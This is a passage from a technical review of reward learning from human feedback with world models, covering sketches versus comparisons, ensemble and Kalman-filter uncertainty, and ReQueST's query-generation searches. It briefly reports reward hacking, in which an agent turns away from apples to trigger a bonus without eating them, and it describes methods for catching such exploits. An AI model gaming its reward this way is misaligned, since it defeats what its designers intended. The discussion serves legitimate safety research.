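Cabi and colleagues note that sketches don't suit tasks in which speed matters or tasks with cycles, such as walking. A walking robot returns to the same pose after every stride, so there is no progress to draw as a curve. Tasks with several stages are also awkward because, as Rahtz and colleagues point out, drawing a single curve for all the stages would require the labeller to remember everything that had happened in the episode.

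### A choice between two clips

Comparisons don't require a scale, and they can rank two ways of walking as easily as two ways of stacking a block. They can also settle the trade-off that the constants leave to the designer. For example, a person who prefers a slow drive on the road to a fast one with two wheels on the grass shows how they weigh speed against safety. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could replace categories in ReQueST, and Kazantzidis and colleagues later used comparisons of imagined driving, along with people's reasons for their choices.

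The drawback is that each answer contains little information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* gives a maximum of one bit. At five seconds per pair, a minute of work yields 12 answers and at most 12 bits, or less if the reward model could already predict some of the answers. A sketch of a 50-frame clip orders 1,225 pairs of frames. Because these orderings all come from one smooth curve, the sketch contains far fewer than 1,225 bits, but it shows where in the clip things went well or badly.

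Poor image quality also affects comparisons more, because one unreadable clip can make a pair unusable. If one clip in seven is unreadable, more than a quarter of random pairs contain at least one. With a sketch, the person can give the blurred frames a zero and still label the others.

For a task with visible progress, such as approaching an object, sketches make better use of a person's time than comparisons. They can also be converted into categories or rankings, whereas a comparison can't be converted into a sketch. Comparisons make more sense when people can judge the whole behaviour but not how good any single frame is.

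### What the network receives

Rahtz and colleagues feed the predicted image directly to the reward network, which has 11 layers and 2.2 million weights and trains in about an hour on one graphics processor. The network receives the same image as the labeller, so its input includes any detail that influenced the label. During planning, however, the world model has to decode an image for every step the planner evaluates. Each plan involves 128 action sequences of 100 steps, or 12,800 images.

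Reddy and colleagues use the world model's latent state without decoding it. In Car Racing, that state combines the 32-number image code and the 256-number hidden state. Each reward network needs only two hidden layers of 256 units. Even with the full state before and after the action as input, it has about 215,000 weights, a tenth as many as the network for the 3D arena. Training on comparisons also takes less computation with a short input, since a pair of 50-frame clips contains 100 images.

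The latent state lacks whatever the encoder dropped, and it may include numbers with no visible effect on the decoded image. The labeller can't have reacted to those numbers, but a reward network trained on latent states with few labels may fit them anyway. The reward network also depends on one world model. If the team retrains the encoder, the same image gets a different code, so they also have to retrain the reward network on the stored clips and labels.

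A third possible input is the output of a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. The image experiment in *Subspace Inference* uses ResNet18, which was trained on ImageNet to name the objects in photographs and turns each picture into 512 features. Features that identify a road may not record exactly how far the car is from the road's edge, and ImageNet contains little that resembles a half-decoded apple. *Subspace Inference* therefore trains the whole network further on the first 150 comparisons before freezing the image part.

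They also averaged the features over all the steps of a segment. Ten colour images of 84 by 84 pixels contain 211,680 numbers, while the average has 512. However, averaging discards the order of the frames, so a clip of an apple vanishing would have the same average as the clip played backwards, in which the apple appears.

Video models preserve the order of frames. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful encoder must capture both the details within frames and the changes between them, because people's preferences depend on both. They use networks trained on large collections of human activity videos. Such a network produces one vector per clip, but a planner needs a reward for each step, so the team uses the vectors only to compare clips.

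### Events that no single frame shows

A network that receives one frame at a time can't distinguish bare floor where the agent has just eaten an apple from bare floor that never had one. More labels or a larger network can't change this, because the input is the same in both cases. In the robot tasks of Cabi and colleagues, the result stays in view, such as a green block on top of a red one, and their reward network does well without memory.

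Rahtz and colleagues gave the category-trained network stacks of five frames, so the apple could appear in the first frame and be gone by the last. At the arena's speed of 60 steps per second, five frames cover less than a tenth of a second. This is enough to detect a disappearance, but not to tell whether a car has already driven over a patch of road. The hidden state that Reddy and colleagues use can hold information from much earlier frames, but the recurrent network learned only to predict images, so it may discard information that doesn't help it do so.

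Rahtz and colleagues kept a single frame as the input to the sketch-trained network. The sketches reward closeness to an apple, so an agent that followed them perfectly would walk up to one and stay there. To make the agent eat the apple, the team added a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The drop is supposed to mean that the agent has eaten the apple. The bonus exceeds the roughly 63 that an agent would collect, after discounting, by earning the full reward of 1 at every step of a 100-step plan.

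The agent sometimes produced the drop another way, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back, and it collected the bonus each time. This worked because labellers were told to give a zero to any frame with no visible apple, whether the apple was gone or merely out of view. The agent could also eat an apple and get no bonus if the predicted reward near it was slightly too low to reach 0.7. Inconsistent sketch heights might otherwise have done little harm, but here they could determine whether the agent had any incentive to eat.

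Rahtz and colleagues concluded that a team should consider carefully at the start of a project whether a network without memory is enough. One way to check is to look for pairs of identical frames that deserve different rewards. If there are any, the team needs to give the network a stack of frames or a recurrent state, or use labels that depend only on what is visible in a single frame.

### Estimating uncertainty

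A reward network outputs a number for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. To choose useful questions, a team needs to estimate how far to trust that number. Reddy and colleagues train an ensemble of four networks that share the same labels and differ only in their random seed. They use the average of the networks' probabilities in the reward formula.

In a simplified case with two categories, if all four networks give a transition a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, they agree that it is ambiguous. If two of them give 90 percent and the other two 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the labels so far fit contradictory answers. Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each network's probabilities from the ensemble's average, which is 0 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. ReQueST searches for clips with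 high disagreement because a new label is likely to change the model there.

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of networks, which matters more with images. Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step. If it stays on during prediction, repeated runs give different outputs, and their spread serves as the measure of uncertainty. *Subspace Inference* notes earlier findings that this measure can be poor.

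The alternative in that study, PreferenceEKF, treats the weights as uncertain quantities and updates a probability distribution over them after every answer. Doing this for all the weights is impractical. The part of the image network that turns features into rewards has roughly 197,000 weights, and a table of how each one varies with every other would have 39 billion entries. The method therefore allows the weights to vary only along a few hundred directions:

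$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $\theta_*$ is a trained starting point, $z$ is a short list of numbers, and the columns of $A$ are the permitted directions. With 500 directions, as in the image experiment, the table has 250,000 entries.

1. Train the network on an initial set of comparisons to get $\theta_*$.
2. Choose the directions. The image version picks them at random, and the standard version derives them from the path that the weights took during training.
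3. Start with a normal distribution for $z$, centred on zero.
4. After each new answer, shift and narrow the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a method from robotics and signal processing for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements.
5. Draw many values of $z$, convert each into a full reward network, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

A case with a single direction shows how step 4 behaves. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and let $g$ be how much the reward difference between the clips changes with $z$. The filter replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line of slope $H = p(1-p)\,g$. With a variance of 0.07 for both $z$ and the noise in the answers, the values used in the study, the shift in $z$ is

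$$\Delta z = \frac{H}{H^2 + 1}\,(y - p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 otherwise. Take $g = 4$. If the model has no idea which clip is better, $p = 0.5$ and $H = 1$, so the answer moves $z$ by 0.25 in one direction or the other and halves its variance. If the model is 98 percent sure and the person agrees, $z$ moves by less than 0.002.

If the model assigns 98 percent probability to one answer and the person gives a different one, $z$ moves by only 0.08, whereas ordinary training on the cross-entropy loss makes its largest corrections in this case. The small update protects the filter against inevitable mistaken answers, but it also slows the correction of a reward model that is confidently wrong about something dangerous. The study recomputes the line several times per answer, but this changes the size of the update only slightly in the example.

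### The image experiment

The researchers tested PreferenceEKF on three control tasks with rendered images, repeating each run with five random seeds. It predicted held-out comparisons about as well as a five-network ensemble, and dropout did worse. The researchers used 150 starting comparisons, compared with 8 for state input, to adapt the network to the new images before any method began selecting its own comparisons.

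PreferenceEKF's main advantage over the ensemble is speed. On the state-based tasks, it trained about five times faster because it processes only the latest answer, while the other methods retrain on every answer. It also predicted preferences better on these tasks, but policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well. Choosing questions actively rather than at random clearly helped the ensemble but gave PreferenceEKF no statistically significant benefit. On the image tasks, the benefit of active choice varied from task to task.

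None of these estimates accounts for information lost in the encoder. In Car Racing, the four reward networks receive the same latent state, and in the image experiment, the sampled networks share one frozen ResNet18. If the encoder drops an obstacle, all the networks can predict the reward for a clear road. Low disagreement means that the labels are enough to determine the reward from the features the networks receive, but those features may omit something the reward should depend on.

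### How few labels are enough

Luu and colleagues say that reward learning usually requires hundreds to thousands of comparisons, while their own method starts from ten. Both the counts reported in the literature and the conditions vary widely.

| | Labels per task | Who gave them | Input to the reward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 comparisons | people | four stacked frames |
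| Cabi and colleagues, robot arm | 585 to 1,201 sketched episodes | people | camera images and arm sensors |
| Rahtz and colleagues, 3D arena | 700 sketched clips | people | one predicted frame |
| *Subspace Inference*, image tasks | 150 comparisons to start | a program | ResNet18 features |
| Luu and colleagues, simulated robots | 10 comparisons | a program | simulator state and action |

Some of the studies that used many labels could have used fewer. In the 3D arena, the agent's performance levelled off at about 250 sketches. Cabi and colleagues also trained a robot to insert a USB key, using 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches during training. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time within eight hours. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) used a vision-language model as the labeller and found that 5 labels per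 round were too few but that 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results.

Luu and colleagues use only ten comparisons and infer labels for pairs of unlabelled clips from them. A video network encodes every clip, and optimal transport matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones at the lowest total distance. Suppose a person prefers clip A to clip B, and the method has to infer how clips C and D compare. The matching assigns a weight of 0.4 to A with C and to B with D, and 0.1 to A with D and to B with C. The evidence that C is better is then $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. Dividing by the largest possible value, 0.25, gives a score of 0.6. The method keeps only pairs whose score is far enough from zero, and trains the reward network on their inferred labels along with the real ones.

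In this way, Luu and colleagues spread ten comparisons over 10,000 pairs for simulated walking tasks and 50,000 for simulated robot arms. They report better results than earlier methods with equally few labels, and meaningful rewards on a real robot. A world model could supply unlimited unlabelled clips for such a scheme. *LEASE* (2024) already generates its unlabelled pairs with a learned dynamics model, but it uses the reward model to label them, so the reward model's mistakes can return as training data. A separate video network avoids that loop, but it might match blurry imagined clips because they are similarly blurred. Spreading labels also can't add a kind of judgement missing from the original ten, so if none of them involves a crash, the inferred labels provide no reliable basis for ranking crashes.

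The smallest counts also come from programs that answer according to a known reward, with few or no mistakes. *Subspace Inference* includes a test on state-based tasks with answers from many people. None of its five methods predicted those answers well, and choosing questions actively didn't help any of them. The researchers suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent.

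## Generating trajectories worth asking about

Labeling 50 transitions of a car cruising down a straight road teaches the reward model almost nothing new. The world model can produce any number of clips like that, so a team needs a way to score how useful a clip's labels would be and to search for clips that score highly.

### The value of an answer

In principle, the right score is the value of information, a concept from decision theory. For reward learning, Reddy and colleagues define it as the improvement in the agent's performance, in the environment where it will eventually work, once the reward model has learned from the new labels. For a trajectory $\tau$, this is

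$$\mathrm{VOI}(\tau) = \mathbb E_{c}\big[V(\pi_{D \cup (\tau, c)})\big] - V(\pi_D)$$

Here $D$ is the set of labels so far, $c$ is a label the person might give to $\tau$, $\pi_D$ is the best policy according to a reward model trained on $D$, and $V$ is how well a policy is expected to do by the person's own judgement.

Suppose a car can stay on the road, which is worth 4, or cut across a patch of gravel. The shortcut is worth 10 if the person considers gravel acceptable and −20 if not, and both are equally likely. Without asking, the car should stay on the road, because the shortcut averages −5. If it can ask first, it takes the shortcut in half the cases and averages 7 instead of 4, so the question is worth 3. Now suppose the road is worth 12. The car stays on it whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing, even though the reward model is just as uncertain about gravel as before.

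Nobody can compute this quantity for image-based driving. With three categories and 50 transitions, a person could label a clip in $3^{50}$ ways, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. For each labeling, the program would have to retrain the reward model, find the new best policy and average over all the trajectories that policy might produce. Even a query with one transition would need three rounds of retraining and planning, and a search would repeat this for many candidates. Reddy and colleagues also assume that the team doesn't know in advance where the agent will be deployed, so there is no environment in which to measure $V$.

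### Four substitutes

ReQueST replaces the value of information with four acquisition functions that are easy to compute. In every round, it generates one trajectory for each function. A Car Racing trajectory has 50 transitions, so the person gives about 200 labels per round.

The first function looks for disagreement among the $m$ reward networks in the ensemble. If $p_i$ is network $i$'s prediction for the category of a transition and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the disagreement on that transition is

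$$d = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_1 \,\|\, \bar p] + \dots + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_m \,\|\, \bar p]}{m}$$

A clip's score, $J_u(\tau)$, is the average of $d$ over its transitions. Labeling a high-scoring clip is likely to change the model's predictions, and the agent can improve only if those predictions change.

Another function is the total predicted reward, $J_+(\tau) = \sum \hat R(s,a,s')$. A planner will later maximise the same quantity, so a clip that maximises $J_+$ previews what the agent would try to do. If the clip shows bad behaviour, the person has caught reward hacking before deployment, and the corrected labels go into the training data.

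Maximizing the opposite score, $J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$, produces clips with the lowest possible predicted reward. Reddy and colleagues include it because it helps in practice, by adding unsafe transitions to training data that would otherwise contain very few. They don't regard it as an approximation to the value of information.

The last function rewards novelty, whatever the predicted reward. It compares every state in the new clip with every state in the labelled clips, using the encoder $f$:

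$$J_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\tau' \in D} \frac{1}{|\tau||\tau'|} \sum_{s \in \tau,\, s' \in \tau'} -e^{-\|f(s) - f(s')\|}$$

Two states with the same encoding contribute −1, two at a distance of 1 contribute −0.37, and two at a distance of 5 contribute −0.007. Moving a clip away from labelled states that it nearly duplicates therefore raises the score a lot, while moving it further from states that are already distant barely changes the score. Novelty is most useful early on, when the ensemble has too few labels for its disagreement to be very informative.

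Reddy and colleagues published clips of what each search finds in Car Racing and plots of where the queries end up after a few rounds in the two-dimensional navigation task.

| Search for | Car Racing clip | Queries in 2D navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Around the borders of the goal and the trap |
| High predicted reward | The car follows the road through a bend | Inside the goal |
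| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as it can | Inside the trap |
| Novelty | The car stands still | In the corners of the map |

A parked car is novel because the recorded data mostly show cars in motion. The corners of the map are more useful, since labels there show that the goal and the trap don't extend that far.

The navigation task also shows how $J_+$ corrects a mistake in the reward model. The agent started with a few labelled demonstrations, in which neutral positions led up and to the right towards good positions inside the goal. The reward model wrongly extrapolated that positions past the goal in the same direction were also good, so the first reward-maximising queries landed in the upper right corner. After the simulated user labelled these neutral, later queries moved into the goal.

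Three of the four scores can miss an error that all the networks share. Suppose no labelled clip contains a pothole, and every network confidently rates potholes as ordinary road. The networks' disagreement is zero, and the predicted reward is neither high nor low. Only the novelty search would favour trajectories with potholes, and only if the encoder places potholes far from ordinary road.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

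An average prediction of 50 percent can mean either that the reward model lacks data or that the situation is borderline. A new label helps in the first case but adds little in the second, because people would label the situation inconsistently.

Take an ensemble of two networks and two categories, safe and unsafe. One network predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of the first prediction from the average is

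$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37$$

By symmetry, the second prediction gives the same result, so the disagreement score is 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural, and equals 1.44 bits). If both networks instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is unchanged, but each prediction equals it, so the score is 0.

Multiplying out the logarithms puts the score in another form:

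$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_i \,\|\, \bar p] = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_i)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all categories are equally likely. The score is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. In the example, this is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.37$ when the networks disagree and $0.693 - 0.693 = 0$ when both are undecided. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the score can be high only if the networks are individually confident but contradict each other, which happens when the labels so far fit several explanations.

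The same quantity is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. Suppose someone picks one of the two networks at random and draws a label from its prediction. Before seeing the label, an observer gives each network a 50 percent chance of having been picked, an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. If the label is "unsafe", the chances become 90 and 10 percent and the uncertainty falls to 0.325 nats, so the label has provided 0.37 nats of information about which network was picked. *Active learning with RESSPECT* (2020), a study of which astronomical objects to observe next, derives this equality for any finite sample of models. *DISCO* (2025) proves a similar result for a model drawn uniformly from a set.

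The mutual-information version is called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Reddy and colleagues mention in a footnote that they did not compare their score with it, but the two scores are equal when computed with the same ensemble, one transition at a time.

The score works less well when a clip contains many similar frames. Because $J_u$ averages over transitions, a clip with one transition at 0.37 and 49 at 0 scores only 0.007, while a clip that stays somewhere mildly uncertain, with every transition at 0.02, scores higher. This may be why the car in the Car Racing clip slows down at the edge of the road. Summing the scores would overstate the information in the clip. Fifty nearly identical frames at 0.37 each would total over 18 nats, but identifying one network out of two takes at most 0.69 nats, and one out of four at most 1.39. *BatchBALD* notes that BALD was designed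 for choosing one example and retraining immediately, whereas practitioners often add up the scores of many examples.

Disagreement also differs from the value of information, as the gravel example showed. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review of how models learn from people's corrections, makes the general point that BALD scores a label by how much it would tell us about the model, but the goal is better predictions in the cases on which the model will be evaluated. Two reward networks may disagree about driving through a lake that no agent will ever reach, and BALD would still give a label for it a high score.

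An ensemble doesn't separate ignorance from ambiguity perfectly. Its networks differ only in their random seed, so they may share the same mistake. If trained on a few contradictory labels, each may also become confident about a borderline case. As a partial check, Reddy and colleagues suggest that labelling can stop once the clips the networks disagree on most also look ambiguous to the person labelling them.

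### Searching with gradients

Since a neural world model and a neural reward network are both differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in each action would change a clip's score.

1. Start from an encoded frame and an initial sequence of actions.
2. Run the world model forward to get the latent state at each step.
3. Apply the reward networks to these states and compute the acquisition function.
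4. Send the gradient back from the score through the reward networks and the world model to the actions.
5. Change all the actions slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat from step 2.

The weights of the networks stay fixed throughout. Apart from its direct effect on the reward at its own step, the action at step $t$ affects the score through all the later latent states:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_t} = \sum_{k > t} \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial z_{k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_{t+2}}{\partial z_{t+1}}\, \frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}$$

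For example, let $y$ be a car's position across the road, with 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge, and let two steering actions move the car sideways, so that $y_2 = a_0 + a_1$. The networks disagree most at the edge, and the score is $-(y_2 - 1)^2$. With both actions at 0, the score is −1 and its slope with respect to each action is 2. A step of 0.1 times the slope raises both actions to 0.2, which moves the car to 0.4 and raises the score to −0.36. The next step moves the car to 0.64 and raises the score to −0.13. After a few more steps, the program has a clip of a car near the edge of the road.

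ReQueST uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each variable. Its full objective also includes the clip's likelihood under the world model, to steer the search away from implausible clips. In the 3D arena, the reward network of Rahtz and colleagues takes images instead of latent states, so the gradient also has to pass through the large image decoder.

The gradient can become too small to be useful. If each step of the world model shrinks small changes by 5 percent, the effect of the first action on the 50th state falls to 8 percent of its initial size. If each step enlarges them by 5 percent, the effect grows more than elevenfold, and the search may become unstable. Category labels can also shrink the gradient. In a classifier with two outcomes, the slope of the predicted probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. When an apple is far away and $p$ is 0.001, the slope is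 about 1/250 of its value at $p = 0.5$, so it gives the search little guidance. This would explain why Rahtz and colleagues suspected that category labels make the search harder, although their category-trained models were too poor for them to test the idea.

The search is also slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real person, generating a single 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds. Their best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, or about four hours of computation. The person spent about 102 minutes labelling those clips, so most of the session was spent waiting. A faster computer would shorten the wait, but longer clips and more complicated environments would need more computation.

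The states within each clip didn't vary much either. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how much they differ, and ReQueST's clips scored 14.38, compared with 25.64 for clips a person made by driving inside the world model. Clips of a car slowing down or standing still would lower the score because their frames are almost the same.

### Searching by sampling

A search can also work without gradients. The program tries many action sequences in the world model, scores the results and keeps the best. This works with any simulator, and Reddy and colleagues suggest it for those that aren't differentiable. The trials are independent, so they can run in parallel. However, a 50-step Car Racing clip has 150 action values, and random sequences seldom contain a precise manoeuvre.

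The cross-entropy method improves on purely random trials by learning from each batch:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence in the world model and score it.
3. Select the highest-scoring sequences, called the elites.
4. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elites, and draw the next batch.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in a system called MoP-RL. The agent plans each action by searching for trajectories with high predicted reward, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. Each search simulates many trajectories that the agent never carries out, and MoP-RL reuses some of them as questions. At one random moment in each episode, it saves the highest-scoring trajectories, called elites, from the last batch of the search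 and non-elites from every earlier batch. It includes the earlier batches because trajectories in the last one are often too alike to compare.

From this pool, MoP-RL chooses the pairs whose answers have the highest mutual information with the reward. It estimates this with an ensemble, again as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, but the outcomes are now "prefers the first" and "prefers the second". If one network gives the first trajectory a 90 percent chance of being preferred and another gives it 10 percent, the pair scores 0.37. If the two trajectories are nearly identical, every network predicts about 50 percent and the pair scores about 0.

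ReQueST searches directly for an informative clip, whereas MoP-RL searches for good behaviour and then picks the most informative pairs from the trajectories generated along the way. Liu and colleagues say these pairs require no extra computation, which is true if the agent already plans with the cross-entropy method. Kazantzidis and colleagues, however, consider the method a significant additional computational burden when it is used to generate questions.

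A more important difference for safety is that MoP-RL's agent acts in the real environment throughout reward learning, guided by an unfinished reward model. It doesn't need to take extra actions there to generate the questions, but it may still have an accident before it has learned what to avoid.

Only one of MoP-RL's four test tasks, Maze-Image, uses images. The other three give the agent a few numbers, such as positions and forces. In Maze-Image, the agent sees a picture of a simple maze and has to reach a corner. The world model is a video prediction network, and the reward network has an LSTM to take earlier frames into account. A program answered the comparisons without mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close to rank.

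After 1,000 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal in 4 of 16 trials, and in 11 of 16 when the reward model had first trained on comparisons derived from ten imperfect demonstrations. To create these comparisons, the program learned to imitate the demonstrations, ran the imitation in the world model with different amounts of random noise, and ranked runs with less noise as better. PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons without a world model, never reached the goal, even with about three times as many real episodes.

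These results show that the approach can work with images, but not much more. Eleven successes in 16 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 86 percent. PEBBLE was a weak baseline because its developers had tested it only on low-dimensional tasks, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to images. They didn't compare MoP-RL with ReQueST or with randomly chosen pairs, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of questions helped.

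The same maze was far easier with coordinates as input. MoP-RL succeeded in all 16 trials after 60 comparisons and 30 training episodes, while PEBBLE needed 200 episodes. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 episodes to train its dynamics model, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. In total, MoP-RL used about three times as much real experience on this task, which is worthwhile only if the dynamics model is reused for several users or tasks.

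The more recent *CRED* (2026), which also selects comparisons by information gain, extends the search to the environment, because the surroundings determine which trajectories are possible and which features of the reward they can reveal. For example, trajectories on a straight road can't show how a person weighs speed against safety in a bend. The Car Racing version of ReQueST takes its starting frames from recordings and searches only over what happens next, so it depends on informative trajectories being possible from those frames.

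### How ReQueST compared with real driving

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users in three domains, using three random seeds per condition. The domains were navigation, Car Racing and MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In MNIST, the user labels images instead of judging behaviour. The program generates an image, the simulated user names the digit, and the model learns to classify. In navigation, a query was also shorter than a real trajectory. Each was a single jump from the starting corner to any point in the square, although the agent itself could move only a hundredth of the square's side per step.

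The researchers mainly compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected queries from the real training environment. In one, the agent acted on the current reward model, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop. In the other, it acted at random. In navigation and Car Racing, all methods started from the same kind of data, a small set of mediocre labelled demonstrations. They report that ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of these baselines.

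For MNIST and navigation, the design made this outcome likely. The MNIST training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, so the baselines' queries could never include a test digit. ReQueST's queries could, because its image model was trained on all ten digits. Similarly, the navigation agent rarely reached the trap during training. Both experiments confirm that generated queries can cover states that real behaviour doesn't reach, provided the generative model covers them.

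ReQueST's higher score in Car Racing is better evidence, because that environment had no such gap between training and test. The score was the true reward earned by an agent that planned with the learned reward model. ReQueST's agent also drove faster than the cautious demonstrations and reached more new road.

The researchers measured reward hacking by the false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classifies as good. An agent that maximises predicted reward will seek out these misclassified states. In navigation, ReQueST made such errors rare, while the baselines still wrongly rated continuing past the goal as good.

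After training on generated queries, the reward model correctly classified 100 percent of the unsafe states in a separate set of trajectories, and its agent never entered the trap. The baseline models identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap in 75 percent of trials. Those agents never reached the goal, so in the remaining trials they must have reached neither the goal nor the trap.

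Both measurements come from the navigation task, where the input is two coordinates and the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand. They show that the search works when there are no images to generate and no errors in the world model. The only measurement for Car Racing is the overall score, which combines progress and time off the road.

### What the search adds

The comparison with real driving changes two things at once, since ReQueST has both a world model and a search. To isolate the search, Reddy and colleagues gave the baseline the same generative model, with queries chosen at random. The baseline simulated random actions in Car Racing, decoded random latent vectors for MNIST, and used random points on the map for navigation.

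ReQueST learned faster than random sampling in MNIST and navigation, and it did considerably better in Car Racing. The first two domains have few dimensions, so random samples soon cover them. In Car Racing, random steering rarely produces a cleanly taken bend or a sustained drive onto the grass, while the search can find either. The Car Racing result is the best evidence that the acquisition functions are worth the extra computation, although it comes from three seeds and a labeller that made no errors on blurry frames.

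To find out which functions mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. Removing disagreement made the results worse in both MNIST and navigation. In navigation, removing any of the other three did no harm, perhaps because the remaining functions covered the same regions. MNIST used only disagreement and novelty, since good and bad behaviour have no meaning there. Novelty helped when there were few labels but hurt later on. The images it produced were far from the labelled ones in the latent space but looked like grainy versions of the same few digits.

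In Car Racing, removing the search for low predicted reward hurt performance most. Unsafe transitions are rare without that search, and the model needs them to learn to recognise the grass. Car Racing was the only task with image-based behaviour, and the function that mattered most there doesn't approximate the value of information. Reddy and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful where a model's uncertainty can be estimated accurately, as in the two simpler domains. The ensemble's estimates may have been less reliable for images, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

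In the 3D arena, Rahtz and colleagues used only the searches for high and low predicted reward. They collected sketches for 500 clips of random movement, trained an initial reward model, and then generated 100 clips with each search. These searches don't require an ensemble, but they don't deliberately look for cases where the model lacks labels. They did not train a comparison model on 700 random clips, so their results don't show how much the 200 optimised clips contributed.

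## Keeping generated trajectories realistic

A search for clips with high acquisition scores also finds clips that score highly only because a network is wrong about them. Suppose a program scores 1,000 equally useful clips, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be about 3.2 too high on average, so choosing the top clip mostly selects for error. A gradient search can find larger errors than picking from a list can.

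Images give the search many ways to exploit errors in the reward network. Suppose the network's output changes by 0.01 when any one of a Car Racing frame's 12,288 pixel values moves across its full range. If the search shifts every value by 1 percent of its range in the direction that raises the output, hardly anyone would notice the change, but the output would rise by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.2. The search can also exploit errors in the world model, which is a neural network too. For example, it may find actions that the world model predicts will carry the car straight through an obstacle.

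ReQueST can limit the search in several ways. For a 50-step Car Racing clip, they compare as follows, from weakest to strongest:

| Restraint | What the search can change | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 626,688 pixel values and 150 action values | Frames turn into static |
| Latent space | 1,632 latent values and 150 action values | Frames don't follow from one another |
| Likelihood penalty | The same values, at a cost for unlikely ones | The clip is likely under the model but makes no sense |
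| Real first frame | 1,600 latent values and 150 action values | Later frames drift away from the real one |
| Actions only | 150 action values | The clip contains the world model's mistakes |

### Searching in latent space

Reddy and colleagues search over latent vectors instead of pixels. A latent vector's 32 numbers can't adjust 12,288 pixel values independently, so the search can produce almost no static and few of the invisible pixel shifts described above. It also needs less computation.

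This restraint is weak on its own. The decoder can still produce noise if the search moves far from the latent vectors of real images. The latent space also doesn't constrain the order of frames, so one frame may show the car on a straight and the next in the middle of a bend. Both look fine separately, but no real drive contains one directly after the other.

### Adding a likelihood penalty

ReQueST therefore adds the trajectory's log-likelihood under the world model to the acquisition score $J$, multiplied by the realism weight $\lambda$:

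$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{z_0, a_0, z_1, \dots, z_T} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(z_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) + \text{constant}$$

The first term penalises unlikely starting frames, and the sum penalises unlikely steps. At $\lambda = 0$, only the acquisition score counts.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of $J$. With three categories, the disagreement score can't exceed 1.1, while the predicted reward of a 50-step Car Racing clip can reach 500. Reddy and colleagues mention this dependence but found that one value generally worked for all four acquisition functions. For MNIST, they used 0.1 when searching for disagreement and 0.01 when searching for novelty.

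A digit is a single image, so its likelihood depends only on the prior over latent vectors. The appendix prints this prior as proportional to $\exp(\|z\|^2)$, without the minus sign that a normal distribution needs. The correct form is

$$p(z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2\right)$$

With the printed sign, the penalty term would reward moving latent vectors away from the origin without limit. The missing factor of ½ only changes the scale of $\lambda$. Reddy and colleagues describe the digits from their disagreement search as ambiguous but coherent, which suggests that the sign error is in the printed formula, not the program.

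### Collocation and shooting

The search above treats both the latent states and the actions as free variables, an approach known as collocation. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) defines latent collocation as optimising the two together, subject to the learned dynamics. ReQueST penalises states that differ from the world model's prediction rather than ruling them out. In shooting, only the starting state and the actions are free, and the world model computes every later state from them.

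A two-step trajectory shows the difference. Let $z$ be a position on a line, starting at 0. An action moves it by at most 1, and the world model predicts $z_{t+1} = z_t + a_t$ with a standard deviation of 1. The reward networks' predictions differ most at position 3, so the acquisition score is $J = -(z_2 - 3)^2$.

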